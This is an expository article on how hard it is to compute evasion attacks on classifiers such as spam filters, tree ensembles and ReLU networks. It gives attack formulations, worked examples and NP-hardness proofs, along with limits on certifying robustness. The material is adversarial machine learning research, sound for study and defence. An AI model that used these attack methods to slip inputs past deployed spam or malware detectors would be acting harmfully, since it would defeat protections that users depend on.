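# Computing evasion attacks on classifiers: how hard the best attack is to find, and what approximate attacks can show

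## What does an evasion attacker have to compute?

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier labels it incorrectly. The attack takes place while the classifier is in use; tampering with its training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. Researchers first studied evasion in spam filtering, where a spammer rewrites a message until the filter accepts it but keeps it readable enough to advertise a product. Malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and image recognition systems face the same problem. The US standards agency NIST lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

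Defenders also have to find such changes if they want to train a classifier on attacked inputs, and so does anyone who wants to measure how well a classifier resists attack.

A spam filter turns each message into a list of numbers x, called features, such as how often each word occurs, and computes a score f(x) from them. If the score is positive, the message goes to the spam folder, and if negative, to the inbox. The label is therefore the sign of f(x), and the points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. In the simplest filters the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, where w gives each word a weight that is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees compute more complicated scores, but the label still comes from the sign. A classifier with many classes computes one score per class and picks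 the class with the highest score. In that case, we can take f(x) to be the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

The spammer wants a low score. Adding innocent words or breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation lowers it, but every such edit makes the message a worse advertisement. Researchers have settled on three ways to trade off the score against the size of the change.

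### Three ways to state the problem

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both the filter and the spammer have costs and payoffs. Their spammer pays for each feature changed and earns a fixed amount if the message gets through. The best plan is to work out the cheapest set of changes that makes the filter accept the message, which they called the "minimum cost camouflage", and to carry it out only if it costs less than it earns. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, put a similar trade-off into one expression, the score plus the cost of modification:

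$$\min_{x'} \; \min\{0, f(x')\} + c(x', x)$$

Here c(x', x) is the cost of turning x into x'. Because of the inner minimum, lowering the score does not help the attacker until the message passes.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, kept the cost and dropped the payoff. They defined the minimal adversarial cost of a classifier as the lowest cost of any input that it labels innocent. When the cost is a distance d from the original input, this becomes the search for the smallest change that flips the label:

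$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign} f(x') \neq \operatorname{sign} f(x)$$

An attack with this goal is called a minimum-norm attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the same problem for networks that recognize images, but also required the network to output a particular wrong label. They called the resulting images "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a network labeled every photograph in a series "ostrich" after barely visible changes.

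Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online later, saw a weakness in the smallest change. An input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop, because the defender can move the threshold slightly. They gave the attacker a fixed perturbation budget ε instead and asked for the lowest score within it:

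$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

For a spammer, the budget might be a number of words. Attacks on neural networks usually maximize the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of minimizing the score. The two are equivalent when there are two classes and the loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong side.

The 2013 papers reached nearly the same attack from different starting points. According to *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, their group was trying to evade spam and malware detectors, while Szegedy's group was trying to understand what deep networks had learned. Szegedy's group expected that changing the label would require visible changes to the object or its background, and was surprised when it did not.

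Suppose the nearest adversarial example to x lies at distance ε\*. An attack can succeed if its budget is larger than ε\* but not if it is smaller, so knowing ε\* answers the yes-or-no question for every budget. Conversely, someone who can solve the budget problem exactly can find ε\* by binary search over budgets. But the attacks return different inputs. A minimum-norm attack returns one that the classifier barely gets wrong, while a budget attack uses its whole budget to find one that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

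Suppose the attacker minimizes a weighted sum of score and distance, f(x') + λ·d(x, x'), for some positive weight λ. The solution also solves the budget problem for the distance it uses, since an input with a lower score at no greater distance would have had a lower total. But if f is not convex, the best attack within some distance budgets may not minimize the sum for any λ. Attackers often minimize a weighted sum as a stand-in for a constrained problem. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve the minimum-distance problem directly, so they minimized a weighted sum of distance and loss, which they noted is exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the remaining step as a line search for the weight that gives the nearest adversarial example.

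### Measuring the change

The answer depends on how the size of a change is measured. Four measures are the most common. L0 is the number of features that change, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, L2 the straight-line distance, and L∞ the largest change to any single feature. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe the attacks that each measure favors. Under L0, the attacker changes very few features but may change them by any amount. L1 also favors changing few features but limits how much they change. L2 favors small changes spread over more features, and L∞ favors a uniform shift of all features. On images, L2 and L∞ attacks look like a faint blur, and L1 attacks look like scattered specks.

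Some of these distinctions vanish when a filter records only whether a word is present. Every change then has size 1, so L1 equals L0, L2 is the square root of L0, and L∞ is 1 however many words the spammer changes. The plain norms also don't account for meaning, so deleting the product's name counts the same as deleting "the". Lowd and Meek allowed for this by giving each feature its own weight in the distance measure.

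### A linear filter, worked through

Suppose a filter has two features with weights (3, 4), and a message has f(x) = 10. Changing the features by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, which has to reach −10 to bring the score down to 0.

Under L2, the shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite the weight vector. Each unit of length in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the boundary is 2 units away. Under L∞, only the largest change to any feature counts, so the attacker can lower both features by the same amount t. This lowers the score by 7t, so t = 10/7. Under L1, the distance is the sum of the changes to both features, so the attacker should change only the feature with the larger weight, by 10/4 = 2.5.

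| Norm | Score lost per unit of change | Nearest change (δ₁, δ₂) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−10/7, −10/7) | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 |

(Strictly, these changes bring the score to zero, and any further step flips the label. The L0 distance is 1, since a large enough change to either feature will do.)

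The score lost per unit of change (5, 7 or 4) is itself a norm of the weights. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the general rule for a linear score:

$$\text{distance in } L_p = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

So L2 pairs with itself, and L1 and L∞ pair with each other. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q, to show that no shorter change can move the score far enough, and then constructs a δ of exactly this length that does. Lowd and Meek showed that when costs are unequal under L1, the attacker should change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If a unit of the first feature cost 1 and a unit of the second cost 2, the attacker would lower only the first, by 10/3, for a cost of 3.33, since using the second instead would cost 5.

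The same example illustrates the other two problems. With an L2 budget of 1, the lowest score within reach is 5, so the attack fails. With a budget of 3, it is −5, so the attack succeeds. For score plus cost, suppose the cost is half the squared L2 length. A move of length t past the boundary then totals 10 − 5t + t²/2, which is lowest at t = 5, where the score is −15 and the total is −2.5. That is better than the total of 0 for leaving the message alone. If the cost doubles to t², the best evading move has length 2.5 and a total of 3.75, so the attacker does better to give up, even though an evading message is still only 2 units away. Li and colleagues replace min{0, f(x')} with f(x') to make the problem easier to solve. With the doubled cost, this replacement yields the move of length 2.5, which evades the filter but which the attacker in their original problem would reject.

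An attacker who adds random noise instead of computing a change typically needs a much larger change. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that for a linear classifier with d features, random noise must be about √d times as large under L2 as the shortest adversarial change, up to a constant factor, to flip the label with even a modest fixed probability. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, √d is 28. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input. Szegedy and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are consistent with this. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly.

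### Finding an attack and failing to find one

Few classifiers have a formula for the nearest adversarial example, as linear ones do, so attackers search for it. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) distinguishes exact attacks from heuristic ones. An exact attack returns the nearest adversarial example or, for a fixed budget, succeeds whenever one exists within it. Heuristic attacks, more generally called approximate attacks, guarantee neither.

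If a search finds an input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong, anyone can confirm it by measuring the change and running the classifier, however crude the search was. If an approximate search finds nothing, such an input may not exist, or the search may have missed it. A failed attack proves that no such input exists only if the attack is exact.

A search on the linear filter that adjusts only the first feature would find a nearest change of length 3.33. Someone who used it to test an L2 budget of 3 would wrongly call the message robust, because a change of length 2 is enough. Biggio and Roli describe a real case of this mistake. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the detector's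 nonlinearity. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. A gradient attack, which follows the slope of the classifier's score, soon evaded nonlinear models too, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

An approximate attack therefore gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Suppose a defender of the linear filter knows only that the score can change by at most 6 per unit of L2 length. That certifies the message up to 10/6 ≈ 1.67, and together with the one-feature search it places the true distance between 1.67 and 3.33. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) derives lower bounds for classifiers that label an input by its closest stored prototype. These bounds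 can be computed efficiently, even in cases where computing the exact distance is NP-hard (a term explained below). In general, though, lower bounds are harder to obtain than upper bounds, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues observe in *Classifier Evasion* for attackers who can only query the classifier.

The same bounds apply to a whole test set. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Suppose a filter labels 95 of 100 messages correctly, an approximate attack flips 35 of those, and certificates prove that 40 of the rest have no adversarial example within ε. The robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%, and a report based on the attack alone would give 60%. Minimum-norm attacks give this upper bound for every budget in one run, which is useful because two models' curves of robust accuracy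 against ε may cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues against ranking models at a single ε for this reason.

Adversarial risk is the corresponding quantity for training. Li and colleagues define it with an attack oracle O, a procedure that takes a malicious input and returns the attacker's modified version:

$$\sum_{\text{benign } i} \ell(g(x_i), -1) \; + \sum_{\text{malicious } i} \ell(g(O(x_i)), +1) \; + \; \text{regularization}$$

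Here g(x) is the sign of the score, ℓ is the loss, and the last term penalizes large parameters. If the loss counts errors, each evasion that the oracle misses makes the computed total one lower than the true total, so a defender who uses a weak oracle minimizes an underestimate.

### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, and it mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. In the decision version of evasion, the question is whether an adversarial example exists within ε of x. Anyone who can compute the nearest adversarial example can answer this, so finding the nearest one is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists within ε.

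A problem belongs to P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Evasion belongs to NP for any classifier that runs in polynomial time on inputs of limited precision, because the adversarial example is the proof. A problem belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Deciding whether the classifier is robust at x belongs to coNP, because one adversarial example proves that it isn't. Nobody knows a comparably short proof of robustness that works for every classifier.

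A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that evasion is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are neural networks built from linear maps and the function max(0, z), and that deciding robustness is coNP-complete. Evasion can be hard even when the score is linear. Dalvi and colleagues showed that the minimum cost camouflage problem is NP-hard for a naive Bayes filter, whose score is a sum of one term per feature. The problem is hard because each feature can take only certain values and each change has its own cost. These results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance (if P ≠ NP), but they don't establish how hard any particular filter is to evade.

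When the optimal attack is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still have an approximation ratio. A ratio of k means that the cost of its answer is never more than k times the minimum. Lowd and Meek applied this standard to evasion and proved a ratio of 2 for linear filters with yes-or-no features when every change has the same cost. A proven ratio holds for every message, unlike the 1.67 from the one-feature search above, which returned a cost of 3.33 for a single message where the minimum was 2.

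Defenders face a question with one more layer, which is whether some choice of parameters keeps the label the same for all changes within the budget. Problems of this form, "there exists a choice such that for all responses", make up the class Σ2P. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust at even a single input is complete for Σ2P. Under a standard conjecture that strengthens P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm could solve every case, even with a device that instantly answered any NP question.

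## Why is finding the best attack hard in the worst case?

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually take another problem that they already know to be NP-hard and show how to rewrite every instance of it as an instance of the new one. Such a rewriting is a reduction. For evasion, the usual starting point is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula over variables that are each true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Here is a formula with two clauses:

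(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)

Making x₁ true and the other two variables false satisfies both clauses. Making x₃ true as well satisfies only the left clause, because all three literals in the right clause are then false. Three variables have only eight assignments, so anyone can check them all, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every formula without exponential work.

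A reduction from 3-SAT to evasion turns any formula into a classifier and a starting input, so that an evading input exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. If the conversion takes polynomial time, a fast exact attack would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, because you could convert the formula, run the attack and see whether it succeeds. The classifier only has to be a model of the type in question, such as a tree ensemble or a ReLU network, and doesn't need to be good at any task.

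### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble scores an input by adding up numbers from many decision trees. Each tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether x₁ > 0.5, and branches on the answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds the number it contributes. Kantchelian and colleagues gave a reduction for these models that is short enough to state in full.

The construction has one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, counting a feature above 0.5 as true. The clause is false on exactly one path, and the leaf at its end holds −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf holds +1.

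In the example, m = 2. The tree for the left clause returns −2 if all three features are at most 0.5, and +1 otherwise. The tree for the right clause returns −2 if x₁ and x₃ are above 0.5 and x₂ is not, and +1 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) therefore gets 1 + 1 = 2, and (1, 0, 1) gets 1 − 2 = −1.

A false clause adds −m, so a single one is enough to make the total negative. If every clause is true, the total is m. If at least one is false, the true ones add at most m − 1, so the total is at most −1. An input therefore has a positive total exactly when it encodes a satisfying assignment. The attacker also needs a starting input with a negative total, which is easy to find because any input that makes one clause false has one. In the example, (0, 0, 0) has a total of −1.

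For tree ensembles, finding any evading input is NP-complete, so the problem is still hard for an attacker who doesn't need the nearest one. It remains NP-complete when the trees are small, since the argument uses trees with only three tests each. The difficulty comes from having many trees that share features. With a single tree, the attacker could check the leaves one by one.

### ReLU networks

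Each neuron in a ReLU network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and returns max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive if z is negative. If the attacker knew which neurons would be active at the best attack, they could find that attack by linear programming in polynomial time, because the network is linear on all inputs with the same activation pattern. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns.

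Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a solver that checks whether a ReLU network has a given property, such as never giving a certain output on a certain range of inputs. They stated that this problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, and that a naive solver may have to split it into 2ⁿ linear problems for a network with n ReLUs. Their test networks had 300 ReLUs each, so a naive solver could face about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear problems, although Reluplex could skip most of them.

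The proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. This works only if some suitable input can be written with polynomially many digits, which they had not shown. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and then solve a linear program. If the linear program has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits, which supplies the missing bound. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that the argument is a special case of a theorem about logical sentences over real addition that Sontag proved in 1985.

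The proof of hardness had a separate flaw in how it used real numbers to represent truth values. Sälzer and Lange repaired it, as did the Reluplex group in a follow-up paper, so the result stands. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

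These results concern a more general problem than evasion, because they allow any linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. They don't show that evasion is hard, since a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Marro and Lombardi proved that evasion itself is NP-complete, whether the attacker's budget is measured in the L∞ norm or another Lp norm. Their result also holds for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

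The reduction starts at the center of the unit box, (1/2, ..., 1/2), with ε = 1/2, so the attacker may set every feature to any value from 0 to 1. A feature above 1/2 counts as true. The network returns label 1 if these values make the formula true and label 0 otherwise, except that the center always gets label 0.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 (false) to 1 (true) at exactly 1/2. Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by assuming that inputs have fixed precision, so two different values always differ by at least some μ > 0. The function (max(0, z) − max(0, z − μ))/μ then rises from 0 to 1 within a gap that contains no inputs. Image formats and ordinary floating-point numbers satisfy this assumption, though the network may need very large weights to produce such a steep rise.

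### A ReLU network for two clauses

A more recent construction needs no steep slopes. Soltanalian (2026) designed it in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* to show that the problem stays hard under small random changes to the weights, but it is also small enough to work through by hand. The network has one hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause, and all its coefficients lie between −1 and 1.

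Give each literal a value v between 0 and 1. The literal "x₁" has the value x₁, and "not x₁" has the value 1 − x₁. Three of a clause's four ReLUs compute how far each literal's value exceeds 1/2. The remaining one computes how far the average of the three values, written v̄, exceeds 1/3. The output is

$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \left[ \frac{2}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\left(0,\, v_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \; - \; \max\left(0,\, \bar{v} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \right]$$

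At a corner of the box, every feature is 0 or 1, and each true literal adds (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3. If a clause has k ≥ 1 true literals, the average is k/3, so the last ReLU subtracts (k − 1)/3 and the clause adds k/3 − (k − 1)/3 = 1/3 in total. A clause with no true literals adds 0, so g at a corner is one third of the number of true clauses.

For the two-clause formula, three inputs give the following values:

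| Input | Literal values, left clause | Adds | Literal values, right clause | Adds | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

We can turn this into a spam filter with the score f(x) = 1/2 − g(x), which puts the decision threshold at g = 1/2. The message at the center has a score of 5/6, so it goes to the spam folder. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1/2 can move it to any point of the box. Moving it to (1, 0, 0) lowers the score to −1/6, so the message gets through. Moving it to (1, 0, 1) lowers the score only to 1/6, so the message still goes to the spam folder.

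The attacker may also choose values between 0 and 1, and the reduction would fail if some such input passed the filter without corresponding to a satisfying assignment. Soltanalian proved that this can't happen, because rounding every feature to the nearer of 0 and 1 (with 1/2 rounding up) never lowers g. The reason becomes visible after some algebra. For each literal in a clause, take the distance from its feature to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of the three distances. The clause then adds

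$$\min\left(\bar{v},\, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - \frac{D}{3}$$

This is never more than 1/3, which is what a true clause adds after rounding. If a clause is false after rounding, the value of each of its literals equals its feature's distance from the nearer corner value. The average v̄ is then D/3, so the clause adds at most 0. Summing over the clauses shows that g(x) is at most one third of the number of clauses that are true after rounding.

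The maximum of g over the box is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. For the example it is 2/3. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most (m − 1)/3 if none does. A threshold of m/3 − 1/6, halfway between these values, separates the two cases. The attack starts at the center, which is always on the spam side because g is −m/6 there, so an evasion exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian also compared the maxima calculated this way with the results of an exact optimizer on 18 random instances with up to 47 clauses and 188 ReLUs, and they matched to within rounding error.

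For some formulas, no attack succeeds. Three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each way of negating them, and every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false. For the formula that contains all eight, g never exceeds 7/3, which is below the threshold of 5/2. The resulting classifier is robust at the center, but proving this requires ruling out an attack at every point in the box.

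The example also shows why the slope of the score can be a poor guide. Close to the center, every clause has an average above 1/3, so each adds 1/3 − D/3. There, g depends on how often each variable occurs but not on which occurrences are negated, although the negations decide whether the formula is satisfiable. For example, the straight paths from the center toward (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have identical scores for the first third of the way. After that, the path to (1, 0, 1) scores worse.

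Wurm describes another network that would work equally well. It has two hidden layers, and its output at a corner of the unit box is the number of true clauses. At any other real input, its output is no higher than at the corner that input rounds to. This also holds outside the box, so an attacker with an unlimited budget faces the same problem.

Soltanalian mentions another network, built from a graph, that needs only two ReLUs per edge. It has one feature per node and sums |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. Its maximum over the box is the answer to MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The function is convex, so it would be easy to minimize over a box, but the attacker has to maximize it.

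### What "worst case" means here

All the results so far assume that P ≠ NP. Even if that is true, some exact attack might be fast on most classifiers, or on all the ones people train.

The two-clause network is easy to attack. Only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) make a clause false, so six of the eight corners evade the filter, and an attacker who picks a corner at random succeeds three times out of four. Finding an attack becomes hard only as formulas grow, and then only for some of them.

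The networks in the proofs are also unlike trained ones, since their weights encode a formula. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely they were to arise in practice. A proof about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the learning algorithm, and they note that such proofs exist only in very specific cases. Kantchelian and colleagues similarly caution that ensembles from common learning methods may be easy to evade in practice.

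The same hardness theorems also limit defenders who want to certify a classifier, because an algorithm that always decided correctly whether a classifier is robust at an input would also decide whether an attack exists there.

### Accepting an attack that is close to the best

Many NP-hard problems are easy to solve approximately, so an attacker might hope for a guarantee like Lowd and Meek's ratio of 2 against other classifiers.

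For tree ensembles, the reduction above already shows that approximating the best attack is NP-hard for any approximation ratio, even a million, because the attack must still return some evading input whenever one exists, and that alone is NP-hard. But this obstacle is rather artificial. For most real image classifiers, it is trivial to find some input with a different label, since a photograph of a different object will do. The attacker wants one that is close to the original.

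*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest adversarial change under L1 to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for a ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio, such as 2 or 10, for all networks. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth and doesn't fix a best ratio for any particular size.

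The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Finding a small cover is hard, though finding some cover is easy, because taking all the sets works if any choice does.

Weng and colleagues state their theorem for algorithms that certify a lower bound on the minimum distance, but it also applies to attacks. If an attack always came within a factor k of the minimum, dividing its distance by k would give a valid lower bound that is also within a factor k of the minimum.

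They also give a stronger conclusion under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance with n variables in 2^o(n) steps. Under ETH, there is a fixed constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm can guarantee the logarithmic ratio in 2^o(nᶜ) steps.

Their experiments were much more encouraging than the theorem. On small networks where Reluplex could compute the exact minimum, their fast lower bounds were within a factor of 2 to 3 of it, though this isn't guaranteed for other networks.

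An attacker with a fixed budget wants the lowest score within reach, and the theoretical results for this problem are even less favorable. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) build on their earlier proof that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The two-clause construction shows why if we subtract the threshold from g, which makes the maximum 1/6 for a satisfiable formula and at most −1/6 for an unsatisfiable one. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the maximum would return a positive value exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so it would solve the satisfiability problem.

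Adding a constant to the output changes every ratio without changing the best attack, so the result above could depend on where zero lies. But hardness remains, in a milder form, if the threshold is left out and the attacker simply wants g to be as large as possible. Soltanalian uses Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment fully satisfies from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. The maximum of g is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for the other kind. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee more than 90% of the maximum.

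For networks of this type, a clever algorithm can't guarantee a much better result than choosing a corner at random. If each clause has three different variables, a random corner makes each one false with probability 1/8, so it reaches 87.5% of m/3 on average.

### Few inputs

Every reduction so far uses one classifier input for each logical variable, so hard instances have many features. Attacks might be easier to find when the number of features, d, is small.

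The best attack is somewhat easier to find when the input has few dimensions. In a network with d input dimensions and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. These n boundaries cut the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. When d is small and n is large, that is far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The score is linear on each region, so an attacker can go through the regions and solve a linear program on each.

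Each additional hidden layer can cut every region into about nᵈ pieces again. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that enumerates them all in roughly that many steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the bound is 10,000 regions with two features and 10²⁰ with ten.

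An algorithm would help more if its running time were some function of d times a fixed power of the network's size, so that d affected only the multiplier. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. Even if the multiplier were 2ᵈ, ten features would multiply the running time by about a thousand.

Froese and colleagues showed that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions. They proved that deciding whether a network with ℓ layers has a positive output for some input is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on play a role similar to NP for problems with a parameter, and most researchers believe that their hardest problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The result also covers approximating the network's maximum output over a box, the set of inputs that an L∞ budget allows. Under ETH, which implies both that belief and P ≠ NP, the exponent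 of the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, so enumerating the regions is essentially optimal for a fixed number of layers. A matching result holds for a fixed number of inputs and a growing number of layers.

The proof for one hidden layer is a reduction from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colors, and the question is whether the graph has k nodes, one of each color, with an edge between every two of them. The network has one input per color, and the value of that input selects a node of that color. This keeps the number of inputs, d, equal to k. With one input per node, d would grow with the graph, and the reduction would prove nothing about small d.

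Each node has its own whole number, and three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 when the input for the node's color is close to that number. For every pair of colors, the network adds the two inputs and produces another spike of height 1 when the sum matches that of two nodes joined by an edge. The numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, so each sum identifies a single pair of nodes.

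Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2 and the blue nodes have 4 and 8. The four possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so only red node 2 and blue node 4 add up to 6. If those nodes share an edge, the input (2, 4) scores 1 for each node and 1 for the edge. With k colors, the maximum score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required group of nodes, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. Setting a threshold between these values turns the graph problem into a search for an input with a score above the threshold.

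The problem can be hard even with a single input if the network is deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether some input meets a given condition on the output is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. An attacker who starts with an input of 1/2 and can change it by up to 1/2 searches the same range.

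The reduction encodes an assignment as one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment that makes x₁ true and x₂ and x₃ false has the digits 1, 3, 3, which stand for 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. To recover each digit, the network checks whether the number is between 1/4 and 1/2, which means the digit is 1, or between 3/4 and 1, which means it is 3. It then multiplies the number by 4, subtracts the digit, and repeats. Starting from 31/64, the first step gives the digit 1 and leaves 15/16, the second gives 3 and leaves 3/4, and the third gives 3 and leaves 0.

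The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between 1/2 and 3/4, in which the network's output can rise gradually. Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work, because the ranges for a leading 0 and a leading 1 touch at 1/2, and a continuous function can't jump there.

Three neurons per layer are enough to read the digits and evaluate the clauses if the input is a valid encoding. But the attacker may choose any number between 0 and 1, and most of these are not valid encodings. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a small subnetwork that runs once per variable and returns zero only for numbers very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings, where n is now the number of variables. A fourth neuron in each layer carries the subnetwork's result through the rest of the computation. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the output either never falls or never rises as the input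 grows, and it has few linear pieces. For two and three neurons per layer with arbitrary inputs in [0, 1], the complexity is still open.

This result depends on very precise inputs. Two encodings can differ by as little as 2 · 4⁻ⁿ, so a formula with 100 variables needs an input of about 200 bits. An 8-bit pixel has only 256 values, so an attacker who controlled one pixel could try them all. The graph reduction needs less precision because the node numbers grow only as the cube of the number of nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes needs roughly 30 bits per input, which fits in a 64-bit number.

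## Does worst-case hardness protect the classifiers people use?

The hardness proofs show that some classifiers are hard to attack at some inputs. This helps a defender only if the classifier in use is one of them and is hard to attack at most of the inputs it receives. Proofs about networks trained on natural data are very difficult, so most of the evidence comes from cases that are easier to analyze, such as random networks and artificial tasks.

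### Noise in the weights doesn't make exact attacks easy

The networks in the proofs encode a formula in exact weights, so the hardness might disappear if the weights changed slightly. Something similar happens with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2004 that its expected running time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the problem's numbers. In their approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, and the running time is averaged only over the random changes.

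Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to ReLU networks. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to each. The noisy values are then rounded and kept between −2 and 2. If an exact algorithm had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, BPP would contain NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a 1/3 chance of error, and most researchers think it does not contain NP.

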